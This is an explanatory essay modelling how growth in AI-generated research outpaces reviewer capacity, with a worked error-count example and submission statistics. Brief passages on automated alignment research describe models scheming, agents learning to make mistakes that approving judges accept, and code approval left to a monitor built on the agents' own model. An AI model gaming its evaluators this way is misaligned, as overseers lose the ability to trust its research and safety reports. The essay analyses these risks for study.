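# Research volume, reviewer capacity and the number of undetected errors in AI-generated research

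## The argument and the terms it uses

Scientific papers contain mistakes. Authors find some before submission, peer review (in which other experts read a paper before a journal or conference accepts it) catches more, and people who later try to use or repeat the work catch others. The rest stay in the literature, where researchers unknowingly build on them. The number of these undetected errors has become a current concern because AI agents (language models that run in a loop with tools such as search and a code interpreter) now write proofs, run experiments and draft whole papers much faster than people can, while much of the checking still requires a human expert.

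The number of undetected serious errors equals the number of papers, times the average number of serious errors per paper, times the share of those errors that no check catches. AI can quickly multiply the number of papers, but the supply of competent reviewers grows slowly. Unless cleaner papers and better checking together offset the growth in papers, the number of undetected errors rises, and it can rise even while the average paper improves.

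### The quantities

A print shop that makes restaurant menus can illustrate the terms. *Output volume* (N) is the number of papers or comparable research outputs that a field produces in a period, like the number of menus the shop makes per week. *Error rate* (e) is the average number of serious errors per paper, like the average number of wrong prices per menu. Some studies instead measure the share of papers with at least one error, which gives a different result when some papers have more than one. For example, a menu with five wrong prices adds five to the total number of errors but only one to the number of menus with errors.

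The shop has one proofreader. *Coverage* is the share of papers that get a real check, so a menu she initials without reading does not count. *Catch rate* (c) is the share of the errors in a checked paper that the check finds. The *miss rate* (m) is the share of all errors that go undetected, or 1 − coverage × catch rate. If she reads half the menus and spots four out of five wrong prices in those, she catches 40 percent of all the wrong prices, and the miss rate is 60 percent. The miss rate depends as much on how many menus she reads as on how well she reads them.

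The proofreader's working hours are the shop's *review capacity*. In research, this is the expert hours available for checking in a period, or the number of papers those hours can check properly. *False alarms* use up some of it, because each time she circles a price that was right, someone has to ring the restaurant. If she cannot read everything, she has to choose, perhaps taking the wedding menus before the lunch specials. This is *triage*, which in research means deciding which papers get scarce review effort, how much, and in what order. The owner cannot learn her catch rate from the errors she reports, because they don't include the ones she misses. He could change ten prices on purpose and count how many she finds, which is a *planted-error test*. *Correlated errors* are errors that tend to occur together because they share a cause, such as a wrong price in the template that appears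 on every menu. The term also covers misses, as when two proofreaders with the same training overlook the same error.

### What counts as an error

An *undetected error*, in this argument, is a mistake that would change a paper's conclusion or its safe use and that no check has found by the time others rely on the paper. Examples include a false result, a proof with a step that does not follow, an experiment that could not have tested its hypothesis (because the model under test had already seen the answers, say), and a conclusion much broader than the data allow. Clumsy prose does not count, nor does a correct result that nobody needed. A flood of trivial papers uses up reviewers' time, but that is a separate problem. A flaw that a colleague spots in a draft does not count either, because it has wasted some effort but nobody has yet relied on the paper.

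In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) made a similar distinction when they used the language model GPT-5 to look for mistakes in 2,500 published AI papers. They counted only objective mistakes, those with a clear right or wrong answer, and ignored novelty, importance, writing quality and grammar. They marked a mistake as potentially substantive if it could change a result, alter its interpretation, or confuse a typical reader in a way that is not obvious. This category includes invalid proofs but not wrong cross-references.

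This category only roughly matches the definition of an undetected error. It includes mistakes that could merely confuse readers. One paper said its dataset had 30 million pairs when it had about 0.3 million, and both the human reviewer and the AI checker called the mistake substantive because it could mislead, although the paper's conclusion might well survive the correction. The category leaves out flaws in experimental design, which make many experiments invalid, because the checker had instructions not to comment on design. It is also hard to apply. Of 263 mistakes that human reviewers confirmed, the checker marked 76 as substantive and the humans marked 86, and they agreed on 62.

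### More papers and more hurried readers

In May 2026 four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, applied this reasoning to alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Their paper, *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), examines a plan that several people in the field have proposed versions of, which is to let AI agents do a growing share of alignment research as they become more capable.

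The paper models AI development as a sequence of agents. Agent N and its human colleagues study how to align a more capable successor, Agent N+1. They then produce an *overall safety assessment*, the institute's term for an estimate, combined from many pieces of research, of how likely an AI system is to be safe. In the paper, this is the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, where scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which joins the workforce that assesses Agent N+2. Early on, people choose the research targets and put the assessment together, while agents build test environments and run experiments. Later, the agents also devise methods and metrics and write more and more of the assessment, and the human role becomes more like that of a funding body reading reports on its grants.

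The passage on volume describes two separate effects. Agents can generate more research more quickly, which means more errors in total. Reviewers may also be under pressure to review large amounts of it quickly, which makes them less likely to catch each error.

Producing more papers raises N. If the error rate and the miss rate stay the same, ten times as many papers contain ten times as many undetected errors. This happens even if a field adds equally careful reviewers in proportion to its output, because doing so only keeps the miss rate from rising. Hurried reading raises the miss rate, m. If reviewers had less time for each paper, undetected errors would increase even in a field whose output had not grown. If both N and m rise, the increases multiply.

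The effect of a higher N is arithmetic, but the claim that hurry lowers the catch rate is empirical, and Bowkis and colleagues support it only by citing a 2012 article by Goddard and colleagues. The claim is plausible. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* studied people supervising an automated system and found that they were 1.75 times less likely to resolve conflicts the automation had missed for each unit by which their workload rose above their own usual level. However, supervising automation is quite different from refereeing a paper.

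Reviewers can also keep to their usual pace, reading as many papers as before, just as carefully, and leaving the rest unread. The catch rate then holds but coverage falls, so the miss rate still rises. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a project at the AI developer Anthropic that faced this problem. The project's agents looked for training methods that would reduce ten known failures of language models, such as deception and sycophancy (caving to a user's stated belief). Each agent cost roughly $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for the project's human researchers. The agents proposed between 44 and 221 methods for each failure, far more than a person could inspect by rerunning them. The team therefore required a short paper on each method before training began, so that people could at least follow what the agents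 had tried. It left the approval of the code to an automated monitor that ran on the same AI model as the agents, Claude Opus 4.8.

### Why alignment research raises the stakes

In most fields, undetected errors are eventually found. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues use the case to show that science has often relied on iteration to correct errors of judgement. There may not be time to correct an overly optimistic safety assessment this way. Developers would use it to decide whether to deploy the next AI system, and if that system is misaligned, they may learn of the error from the harm it does. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for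 colleagues by a member of the institute's alignment team, describes the difficulty in terms of feedback. In many kinds of work, people can try something, observe the outcome and adjust, but alignment research may lack tasks where this is reasonably safe.

None of this requires a treacherous machine. Bowkis and colleagues expressly set aside the possibility that agents sabotage the research, and also the possibility that people and agents together find no solution and know it. They are concerned with a research program that fails while everyone in it sincerely believes it has succeeded. The mechanism is mundane. Developers train agents partly on human approval. On some tasks, such as judging how far a laboratory test of honesty predicts what a system will do in the world, human judgement is itself systematically wrong, and so agents learn to make the mistakes that their judges would accept.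 (The paper also gives reasons why reviewers would find such mistakes harder to spot than a human colleague's, and explains how individually sound papers can add up to a false assessment when they share assumptions.)

Some alignment research is less exposed than the rest. Chen and colleagues cite the institute's paper and argue that their own project was comparatively safe to automate because a benchmark, a standard test with fixed scoring, decided whether a method worked. A benchmark guards well against methods that do not do what their papers promise, but whether it captures the failure people care about is still a judgement, and Chen and colleagues themselves describe their benchmarks as proxies. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, is more hopeful about empirical alignment work in general. He thinks much of it looks like normal science, which people have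 a pretty good record of evaluating, although he too thinks that evaluation problems in other fields may carry lower stakes.

A commenter on *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, the summary that the institute's team posted on the forum LessWrong, doubts that false confidence is the main danger. The commenter expects people who know that AI research contains mistakes to discount it, so that millions of AI papers might shift their views only as much as thousands of human papers would. The loss would then be mostly in productivity. This objection has some merit, since discounting is a crude check on errors. But the discount has to be about the right size, and readers can't set it without some idea of how many errors went undetected.

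### Cheap ideas and scarce verification

The mathematician Terence Tao sees the same imbalance across science. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Terence Tao*, from March 2026, he said that AI had driven the cost of generating ideas "down to almost zero", much as the internet had done for communication, and that the bottleneck was now verifying and evaluating them. Scientists can debate a single paper and reach a consensus in a few years, but he said this does not work for a thousand papers a day. Many journals already report a flood of AI-generated submissions. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* adds a comparison from his writing, which likens journals and conferences to old, narrow roads that were made for people and carriages but are now open to cars.

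Tao also gave an example of a wrong idea that passed its checks for a long time. The astronomer Johann Bode fitted a pattern to the distances of the known planets from the sun. Uranus matched the pattern when Herschel discovered it, and so did Ceres, and people became excited about a new law of nature. Then Neptune was discovered, far from where the pattern predicted. Kepler's third law of planetary motion had rested on about the same six data points, but it happened to be right.

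His remark is about ideas, however, and a bottleneck by itself only creates a backlog. An unverified theory does no harm while nobody uses it. It becomes an undetected error if it is wrong and people use it before anyone has found out, perhaps because a deadline is close or because they assume that published work has been checked. Faster reviewing may not clear the backlog either. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey of AI in scholarly publishing, finds that trustworthy evaluation remains harder to scale than research production, and that quick machine-written reviews help only if the human work of verifying them and settling disagreements does not grow at the same rate.

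The argument neither assumes nor implies that AI papers are worse than human ones, or that most of them are wrong. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) describe telling groups of coding agents to make progress in several areas of optimisation theory and physical science, without supplying any scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced research notes, paper drafts and formal proofs that they estimate would take them months to review in full. They found no major scientific error in the part they have checked. This is encouraging, but they were checking their own project and the check is far from complete. They still have many results that may be mostly right, with no way to tell which ones are wrong. They point out that publishing has always assumed that authors check their work first, with peer review as a second check. An author who produces more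 than they can read has skipped the first check, and no journal has a procedure to replace it.

Bowkis and colleagues also suggest that AI-generated alignment research could contain more errors, even after human review, than equivalent research by people. This claim is about the error rate (errors per paper) and the miss rate (the share of errors that reviewers miss), not the number of papers. The argument about volume would hold even if the claim were false, but it would fail if either rate fell enough to offset the growth in papers.

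## How the count of undetected errors is calculated

Cleaner papers or better checking can offset a growth in volume, but only if they improve by enough, and a little algebra shows how much is enough. Let U be the number of undetected errors in a period. In symbols, the product of output volume, error rate and miss rate is

U = N × e × m

Suppose reviewers can properly check R papers in the period and catch a share c of the errors in each. As long as N is no larger than R, every paper gets a check, and one more paper adds e × (1 − c) undetected errors. Once N exceeds R, coverage drops to R/N and the miss rate becomes 1 − cR/N. Putting this into the formula gives

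U = N × e × (1 − cR/N) = e × (N − cR)

The reviewers remove e × c × R errors regardless of N, so each paper beyond capacity adds all e of its errors to the undetected count. In the menu shop, once the proofreader's week is full, each additional menu goes out with all its wrong prices.

U rises when the growth rates of N, e and m sum to more than zero, because the growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. If the number of papers rises by 10 percent in a year, errors per paper fall by 5 percent and the miss rate rises by 2 percent, U rises by about 7 percent. The sum is exact for continuous growth and close enough for small yearly changes. For large changes, multiplying the factors is safer. If the number of papers doubles and errors per paper halve, the total number of errors stays the same, but adding +100 percent and −50 percent would give a 50 percent rise.

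### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A field has 5,000 hours of expert review a year. A reviewer who spends t hours on a paper catches a share 1 − exp(−t/5) of its errors, where exp is the exponential function. Every additional three and a half hours or so of review halves the number of errors still undetected. The reviewer finds 18 percent of the paper's errors in the first hour, 8 percent in the fifth, and 63 percent over all five hours.

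The curve has this shape if each error has the same chance of being found in every minute of reading. It comes from search theory, which began in a US Navy group that hunted submarines in the Second World War. Koopman (1957) completed a three-part series on the theory, including how to distribute a limited search effort. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, de Guenin (1961) called the exponential curve fairly realistic for many military uses but saw definite drawbacks in others, and extended the theory to curves of any shape. Achim (2026) uses the same form in *The Verification Bottleneck*, an economic model of peer review, but for the chance that a reviewer confirms a sound idea, not the chance of finding a mistake. Nobody has shown that reviewers' catch rates follow the curve exactly, but its most important feature for the example is that each extra minute of reading finds fewer errors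 than the one before.

At first the field produces 1,000 papers a year with an average of 0.5 serious errors each, or 500 errors in all. Each paper gets five hours of review, and reviewers catch 316 of the errors and miss 184.

Then AI makes papers easier to produce and more accurate. The field now produces 10,000 papers with an average of 0.1 errors each, a fifth of the earlier rate, but the total number of errors has doubled to 1,000. Reviewers still have 5,000 hours. If they spend the usual five hours on each of 1,000 papers and leave 9,000 unread, they catch 63 errors and miss about 937. If they spend half an hour on every paper, they find 9.5 percent of the errors, so they catch 95 and miss about 905.

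Either way, roughly five times as many errors go undetected as before. They are spread over ten times as many papers, so the average per paper has halved, from 0.18 to 0.09. A reader of a single paper is better off, but the literature as a whole contains about 720 more undetected errors. Of these, 500 come from the increase in total errors and about 220 from the fall in the number that reviewers catch.

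To bring the count back to 184, the error rate would have to fall to about 2 percent, or one serious error in every 50 papers. With half an hour per paper, the miss rate is 90.5 percent, so the error rate e has to satisfy 10,000 × e × 0.905 = 184. Checking 1,000 papers fully instead gives almost the same answer. Volume rose tenfold, but the error rate has to fall about 25-fold from its original 50 percent because the miss rate also rose about 2.5-fold, from 37 percent to 90.5 percent.

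The same thing happens with slower growth. When total hours are fixed and reviewers spread them evenly, a 1 percent increase in papers takes 1 percent off the time each paper gets. In this example that raises the miss rate by t/5 percent, where t is the current number of hours per paper. The growth condition becomes

(growth of N) × (1 + t/5) + (growth of e) > 0

At five hours per paper the bracket equals 2, so errors per paper have to fall by 2 percent for every 1 percent increase in papers to keep the count steady. At half an hour per paper the bracket is only 1.1, because most errors already go undetected and the miss rate has little room to rise. The early stages of a rapid increase in papers therefore weaken checking the most. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) report in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* that submissions to the preprint server arXiv in the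 first eight months of 2026 were 26.8 percent higher than in the same months of 2025. If the field in the example grew that much in a year with no extra review hours, errors per paper would have to fall by 36 percent to hold the count at 184.

### Why hours limit what reviewers can find

Reviewers catch fewer errors after the total has doubled because they do not know in advance which papers contain errors, and they spend most of their time reading papers that have none.

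Reviewers find errors fastest when they start reading a paper, before they have caught the easy errors. In the example, that starting pace is e/5 errors per hour, where e is the average number of errors per paper. Finding one error therefore takes an average of at least 10 hours when papers average 0.5 errors, and at least 50 hours when they average 0.1. Multiplying the starting pace by 5,000 hours gives the most errors that reviewers could catch, 1,000 × e, which is 500 at the old error rate and 100 at the new one. Even a million papers would not raise this limit, since reviewers could only skim more of them. At the new error rate, reviewers who spend half an hour on each of 10,000 papers already catch 95 of the possible 100.

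A lower error rate therefore reduces both the number of errors in the literature and the number that reviewers find per hour. Reviewers needed about 16 hours to find an error at first and 53 hours later. A lower error rate (e) still always lowers the number of undetected errors (U) when everything else stays the same, but review contributes less and less just when a field with many more papers needs it.

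Lei You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, reaches a similar limit in a more general model of scarce attention. A checker can screen K records with little effort but examine only B of them closely, and a share p of the records is worth examining. Choosing at random yields B × p useful records, so the yield falls as useful records become rarer. Perfect screening raises the yield to its maximum, B. In the example, a screen that always picked out the flawed papers would let reviewers spend five hours on each of the 1,000 papers with an error (assuming one error in each). They would then catch 632 errors instead of 63.

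Real screens are much weaker, but You's model suggests that they can still help. For weak screens, the improvement over random choice grows roughly with the square root of J × K × B, where J measures how much the screen reveals, so screening four times as many records about doubles the improvement. But when B is much smaller than K, large gains require a screen that gives a few records exceptionally high scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, the gain grows only logarithmically. Even with a perfect screen, the hours would limit how many errors could be found. In the example, 5,000 hours could find at most 1,000 errors if each flawed paper had one, however many papers the field produced.

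### Spreading the hours or concentrating them

Reviewers catch more errors by spending half an hour on every paper than by spending five hours on a tenth of them, because they find 18 percent of a paper's errors in the first hour and only 8 percent in the fifth. If the papers look alike, spending that fifth hour on an unread paper instead more than doubles the number of errors found in it. Shifting time in this way continues to increase the total caught until every paper gets the same amount of time.

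Search theory gives the same answer. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (Hong, 2026) considers a target that is equally likely to be in either of two places, with the exponential curve applying to both. The best plan splits the effort equally between them, and the same holds for any finite number of equally likely places. *On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans* (2022) proves that with this curve the best plan spreads additional effort evenly over the area already searched, so any hours that become available later should also be divided equally among the same places. In Achim's model, an editor who can see the quality of each paper follows a more general version of the rule, assigning time so that one more hour would establish the same amount of value on any paper under review.

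An even split of time is no longer best if errors are easier to find in some papers than in others. In another of Hong's examples, searching works twice as fast in one place as in the other. A searcher with very little time should spend all of it in the fast place. With plenty of time, the slow place should get the larger share, because further searching in the fast place soon adds little. By the same logic, hurried reviewers should start with papers whose errors show up quickly, perhaps because the data and code are available, while reviewers with plenty of time should spend more of it on the difficult papers.

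Papers may also take longer to check on average. In Achim's model, a broader paper needs proportionally more hours for the same depth of review. If AI tools made the average paper in the example twice as broad, and errors took twice as long to find, reviewers spending half an hour on each paper would catch 49 errors instead of 95.

Spreading reviewers' time across all the papers catches 95 errors, while concentrating it on some of them catches 63. That is a large relative difference in errors caught, but the number missed hardly changes, at 905 and 937 respectively. When reviewers have time to find at most a tenth of the errors, no way of dividing that time among similar papers will return the number of undetected errors to its earlier level.

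The case for spreading review time across all papers also assumes that reviewers can find errors as soon as they open a paper, which most reviewers would question. Suppose a reviewer first needs an hour to learn the notation and get the code running. Half an hour on every paper then catches nothing, and all 1,000 errors go undetected. Five hours on each of 1,000 papers includes four useful hours per paper and leaves 945 errors undetected. The best plan, just under four hours on each of about 1,300 papers, leaves 944. Under this plan, a reviewer moves on when the rate of finding errors drops to the average for that paper so far, counting the start-up hour. The original field would have missed 225 errors with the same start-up hour, so the count still rises about fourfold.

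Even a short start-up time can matter. If it were six minutes, spending half an hour on every paper would catch 77 errors. The best plan would be to spend about an hour on each of 4,700 papers, which would catch 82 errors and leave more than half of the papers unread. Some start-up time seems unavoidable in practice, which is a reason to check fewer papers properly instead of glancing at all of them.

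### When capacity grows too

Review hours in the example have so far been fixed, but a growing field also trains more people who can review, and AI tools may speed them up. If hours grew in proportion to papers, there would be 50,000, again five for each paper. Reviewers would catch 632 errors and miss 368. That is far fewer than the 905 missed with fixed hours, but still twice the original 184, because volume rose tenfold while errors per paper fell only fivefold.

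With an error rate of 0.1, bringing the count of undetected errors back to 184 would take about 85,000 hours, or eight and a half hours per paper. If the error rate had not fallen at all, it would take about 165,000 hours, 33 times the original number, or sixteen and a half hours per paper. Capacity has to grow faster than volume here because each paper needs a more thorough check than before, and reviewers find fewer errors with each additional hour on a paper.

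| Papers | Errors per paper | Review hours | Time per paper | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 5,000 | 5 hours on all | 316 | 184 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 5,000 | 5 hours on 1,000 papers, none on the rest | 63 | 937 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 5,000 | 30 minutes on all | 95 | 905 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 5,000 | 30 minutes on all | 19 | 184 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 50,000 | 5 hours on all | 632 | 368 |
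| 10,000 | 0.1 | 85,000 | 8.5 hours on all | 816 | 184 |

*Illustrative figures, without start-up time. The error rate in the fourth row is rounded from 0.0203.*

Checking faster has the same effect as adding reviewer hours. If reviewers have 5,000 hours and the error rate is 0.1, a tool that let them find as much in 18 minutes as they used to find in five hours would keep the number of undetected errors at 184.

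In *AI-Augmented Research*, Kuhle (2026) models whether checking can keep up with writing. Readers have a fixed amount of attention, and each check uses some of it. As the cost of writing approaches zero, the number of papers grows without limit while the number that readers verify stays the same, so the verified share approaches zero. The verified share rises instead if AI reduces the attention needed per check proportionally more than the cost of writing. In one of Kuhle's scenarios, readers can verify every paper by the time the cost of writing has halved and the attention per check has fallen to a quarter.

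Kuhle assumes in the baseline that a check finds every error, so checking everything leaves no errors undetected. If checks are imperfect, a share 1 − c of all errors remains even when everything is checked, and U keeps growing with volume unless e falls or c rises.

The number of reviewing hours could also fall. In Achim's model, reviewers volunteer less time when they expect each hour to accomplish less. If real reviewers behaved this way, a field where finding an error took 53 hours instead of 16 might get fewer reviewing hours.

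### Getting the inputs right

The formula is simple, so most mistakes in using it come from the inputs. The miss rate, m, must be the chance that checks miss an error that is present. Search theorists define detection in the same way, as the chance of finding a target with a given effort if the target is in the place they search. The miss rate is easy to confuse with the share of approved papers that contain an error. In the example with half an hour per paper, that share is about 9 percent, but it depends on both how often errors occur and how often reviewers miss them. Using it as the miss rate would give 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.09 = 90 undetected errors instead of 905.

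Planted-error tests give the miss rate that the calculation needs, because the tester knows where every error is. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best single AI system caught 71, a miss rate of 29 percent for errors of that kind. Counts of mistakes in published papers are harder to use. Bianchi and colleagues' AI checker found an average of 4.66 mistakes per published AI paper. That figure is too low to be the number of mistakes per submitted paper, because it includes only mistakes that remained after authors and referees had finished and that the checker noticed. It also includes many minor mistakes along with the serious ones.

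The miss rate also has to be an average over errors, not over papers. Writing it as 1 − coverage × catch rate assumes that papers with errors are as likely to be checked as papers without. Suppose reviewers check half of all papers and would catch every error in them, but they prefer work from careful, well-known groups, and all the errors are in the other half. The formula gives a miss rate of 50 percent, but the actual miss rate is 100 percent. If reviewers instead check the papers most likely to contain errors, the miss rate can be lower than the formula gives.

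N should count only papers that people rely on. In Kuhle's model, readers ignore unverified papers by authors with weak reputations and trust unverified papers by authors with strong reputations, so only errors in the trusted papers cause damage. If nobody ever used half of the 10,000 papers, the errors in that half should be left out of the count.

The error rate e and the miss rate m can also move in opposite directions. The exponential curve treats all errors as equally hard to find, but some are much easier than others, and tools that correct papers before review will probably remove the easy ones first. Suppose that 400 of the 500 errors in the original 1,000 papers are easy and 100 are hard, and that five hours of review catch 75 percent of the easy ones and 15 percent of the hard ones. Reviewers then catch 63 percent overall, as before, and miss 185. If an AI tool removes every easy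 error before submission, the error rate falls fivefold, from 0.5 to 0.1, but the miss rate rises from 37 to 85 percent, so the number of undetected errors falls only from 185 to 85. If the field also grew to 10,000 papers with the same 5,000 hours of review, reviewers would miss about 985 of the 1,000 errors, however they divided their time.

Software testing offers some support for this pattern. *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?* (2026) found that in C and C++ programs, the defects that remained after testing were harder to find than those testers had caught, and took more time and more complex changes to fix. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models the rate at which security flaws are discovered in new software as falling along a power law. Testers find the easy flaws early, but some take a very long time to surface. The exponential curve underestimates how long flaws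 like these take to find, because it implies that a few more hours will always find most of what is left.

In AI-generated research, the miss rate may rise further if agents trained on human approval learn to make the mistakes that their judges accept. Bowkis and colleagues add that agents may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Cleaner papers still help, and in the example with easy and hard errors, the tool prevented 100 undetected errors. But when e falls fivefold, U falls by less than that.

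Correlation between errors in different papers does not change the expected count, but it does change how far the actual count is likely to be from it. The expected count is the sum of the expected values for each paper, whether or not the papers have anything in common. Suppose each of the 10,000 papers with half an hour of review has a 9.05 percent chance of containing one undetected error. If the papers are independent, the expected count is 905 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 29. If any two papers have a correlation of just 0.01, the expected count is still 905, but the standard deviation is about 290. If all the papers share one source of error, there is about a 91 percent chance that none of them contains an undetected error and about a 9 percent chance that all 10,000 do.

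As papers accumulate, independent errors average out, and the count of undetected errors becomes more predictable relative to its size. Errors with a shared cause do not average out, so they account for more of the remaining uncertainty. Bowkis and colleagues describe how such errors could arise once agents design their own measures of alignment, since a flaw in a measure would carry over into all later research that optimises for it. Reviewers who estimated the number of undetected errors from a sample of papers that did not use the measure would see no sign of the flaw.

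## How fast research output and review capacity are growing

In the worked example, a field's output rose tenfold while its review hours stayed the same. Total research output is growing more slowly than that, but much faster than it was a few years ago. Some organisations have also recruited many more reviewers.

### Submissions

The most detailed figures come from arXiv, a free server where researchers, mostly in physics, mathematics and computer science, post papers before peer review. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives arXiv's own counts of submissions for three Septembers: 9,869 in 2016, 20,569 in 2024 and 40,363 in 2026. Average growth rose from just under 10 percent a year between 2016 and 2024 to 40 percent a year between 2024 and 2026. The Polish broadcaster RMF24 puts the September 2025 count at 26,646, so submissions grew 30 percent in the year to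 that month and 51 percent in the year after.

One month can be unusual, and the annual totals rose more gently until 2026. arXiv received 208,493 submissions in 2023, according to its *Annual Report 2023*. Achim cites totals of 248,823 for 2024 and 284,486 for 2025, increases of 19 and 14 percent. In the first nine months of 2026, arXiv received 270,685 submissions, 30 percent more than in the same months of 2025, according to the Spanish technology site Xataka. Combining RMF24's figure for September 2025 with the 26.8 percent rise that Nee and colleagues found for January to August gives the same 30 percent increase.

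Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October 2026, another record, even though it had just limited each submitter to two papers a month. October is a day longer than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1 percent.

Growth differs widely between fields. The Insider, a Russian news site, reports that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence section rose more than sixfold in two years while those to other sections doubled. The other sections must have grown somewhat less than that on average, because arXiv as a whole did not quite double. Theoretical high-energy physics grew much less. Counted by original date, that section had 544 papers in January 2025 and 617 in January 2026, a rise of 13 percent. Woit (2026), in *Looks Like it is Happening…*, first counted 659 and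 1,137, but a commenter then pointed out that the search might be dating each paper by its latest revision, which would inflate the counts for recent months.

In AI research, conferences do much of the work that journals do elsewhere, and reviewers read full papers. Submissions to NeurIPS, one of the largest, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* gives these totals but miscalculates the rise as more than 220 percent. It is 128 percent, or about 18 percent a year. At ICLR, another large AI conference, an analysis by Knight found that annual growth went from 25 percent before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 to 59 percent afterwards, as *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* reports. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000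 papers from 75,000 authors. That was about double the previous year's number, according to Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*

Journal submissions are growing faster too. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Growth Always Good News* (2026) reports that journals using ScholarOne Manuscripts, a submission-handling system, received 33 percent more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, after a 17 percent increase the year before. Achim cites company reports that Elsevier's submissions rose by about 20 percent in 2025, to more than 4.2 million, and Springer Nature's by more than 30 percent, to 3.1 million. By comparison, the number of scientific publications grew by roughly 4 to 6 percent a year over much of the twentieth century.

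Journal figures count submissions, so a paper that three journals reject and a fourth accepts is counted four times. If authors resubmit faster, submissions can rise even if the number of papers doesn't. Each submission still takes editors' time, and perhaps reviewers' time. arXiv's totals are a better guide to output volume (N), although they probably include many papers that nobody will ever rely on.

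### How much of the growth comes from AI

Boboris writes that AI tools are "helping drive" the increase at arXiv but does not estimate their share. Extending the earlier trend gives a crude estimate. If arXiv had kept growing at its 2016–2024 pace, it would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026. It received about 15,600 more, so nearly two in five submissions were above the trend. This excess may overstate AI's share because it reflects everything that changed after 2024, including any influx of people into AI research. It may also understate the share because AI may already have raised the 2024 figure, since ChatGPT was almost two years old by then.

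Gartenberg, Hasan, Murray and Pierce, four editors of the management journal *Organization Science*, studied 6,957 submissions to the journal over five years. They used the first two years, before ChatGPT's release, as a baseline. WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals* describes how they ran the submissions through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates how much of a text AI wrote. Submissions rose by 42 percent after ChatGPT's release, and much of the increase came from manuscripts with high AI scores. The journal rejected most of those, many at the first screening by deputy editors.

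This is better evidence than a rising total, but it does not show what caused the growth. If authors who would have submitted anyway began to write with chatbots, the number of high-scoring manuscripts would rise whatever the cause of the growth. Pangram assesses only wording, so its scores do not show whether AI ran the analysis or whether an author used it only to correct the English. The data also cover only *Organization Science*, one journal in one field.

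Kusumegi and colleagues examined 2.1 million preprints and compared individual authors' output before and after they appeared to start using AI. According to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, output after adoption was 36 percent higher on arXiv, 53 percent higher on the biology server bioRxiv, and 60 percent higher on SSRN, which mainly serves the social sciences. These differences are large, but AI may not have caused them.

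Renault and colleagues dispute that adopting AI raised authors' output. Kusumegi and colleagues dated each author's adoption from the first paper that a detector flagged as AI-assisted. An author whose output is rising has more papers that could set off the detector, so the method tends to classify authors as adopters when they are becoming more productive for other reasons. Renault and colleagues ran simulations and placebo tests in which AI use had no effect on output, and found similar increases after "adoption". AI may still make authors more productive, but this method can't measure by how much.

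Filimonovic and colleagues matched authors in the social and behavioural sciences who had adopted AI with similar authors who had not. They estimated that adopters were 15 percent more productive in 2023 and 36 percent more in 2024. Matching helps, but they too inferred adoption from the text, so some of the same bias may remain. Their figures also predate the steepest growth at arXiv. The evidence as a whole suggests that AI accounts for a substantial part of the recent increase, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the share.

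The number of undetected errors depends more on how much research output grows than on why it grows. Ten thousand additional papers need checking whether AI or newly hired researchers wrote them. The cause matters for forecasting, because a field can hire only so many people, but an author using AI agents can produce far more papers than they could write alone.

### What automated systems produce

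Some systems already produce complete papers without a human author for each one. In a public deployment, the Fully Automated Research System (FARS) produced 166 papers on 67 topics in AI and machine learning, and kept the proposals, code and logs behind them. Reviewers then wrote 282 structured reviews of 140 of these papers, about two per paper, scoring them on a scale like ICLR's. The mean score was 3.17, and only 16 papers (11.4 percent) averaged at least six. Reviewers therefore put most of their work into papers that would have had little chance at a leading conference.

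Maupin and colleagues showed that three differently worded biomedical manuscripts could each be ready in about two hours, and that all three stayed below the warning thresholds of plagiarism-detection software. The same team examined 3,465 studies of selected links between exposures and health outcomes in NHANES, a large American health survey, and judged 411 of them effectively redundant. Redundant papers add to reviewers' work even when they are correct, and any that are wrong repeat a mistake already published.

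Machine time is also cheap. At the hourly rates in Anthropic's project on alignment failures, an agent could take more than 30 times as long as a person to do the same work and still cost less. This comparison leaves out the time people spend setting the task and reading the results.

A single organisation can now release papers in bulk. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model and described them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step, and OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors. The number of manuscripts was almost 2 percent of the number of papers arXiv received that month.

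AI also speeds up revision. In a randomised experiment with 31,020 arXiv manuscripts, authors who received tailored AI feedback were about 13 percent more likely to post a revised version within a month. Revisions may remove errors, but they can also introduce new ones that a check of the first version would not catch.

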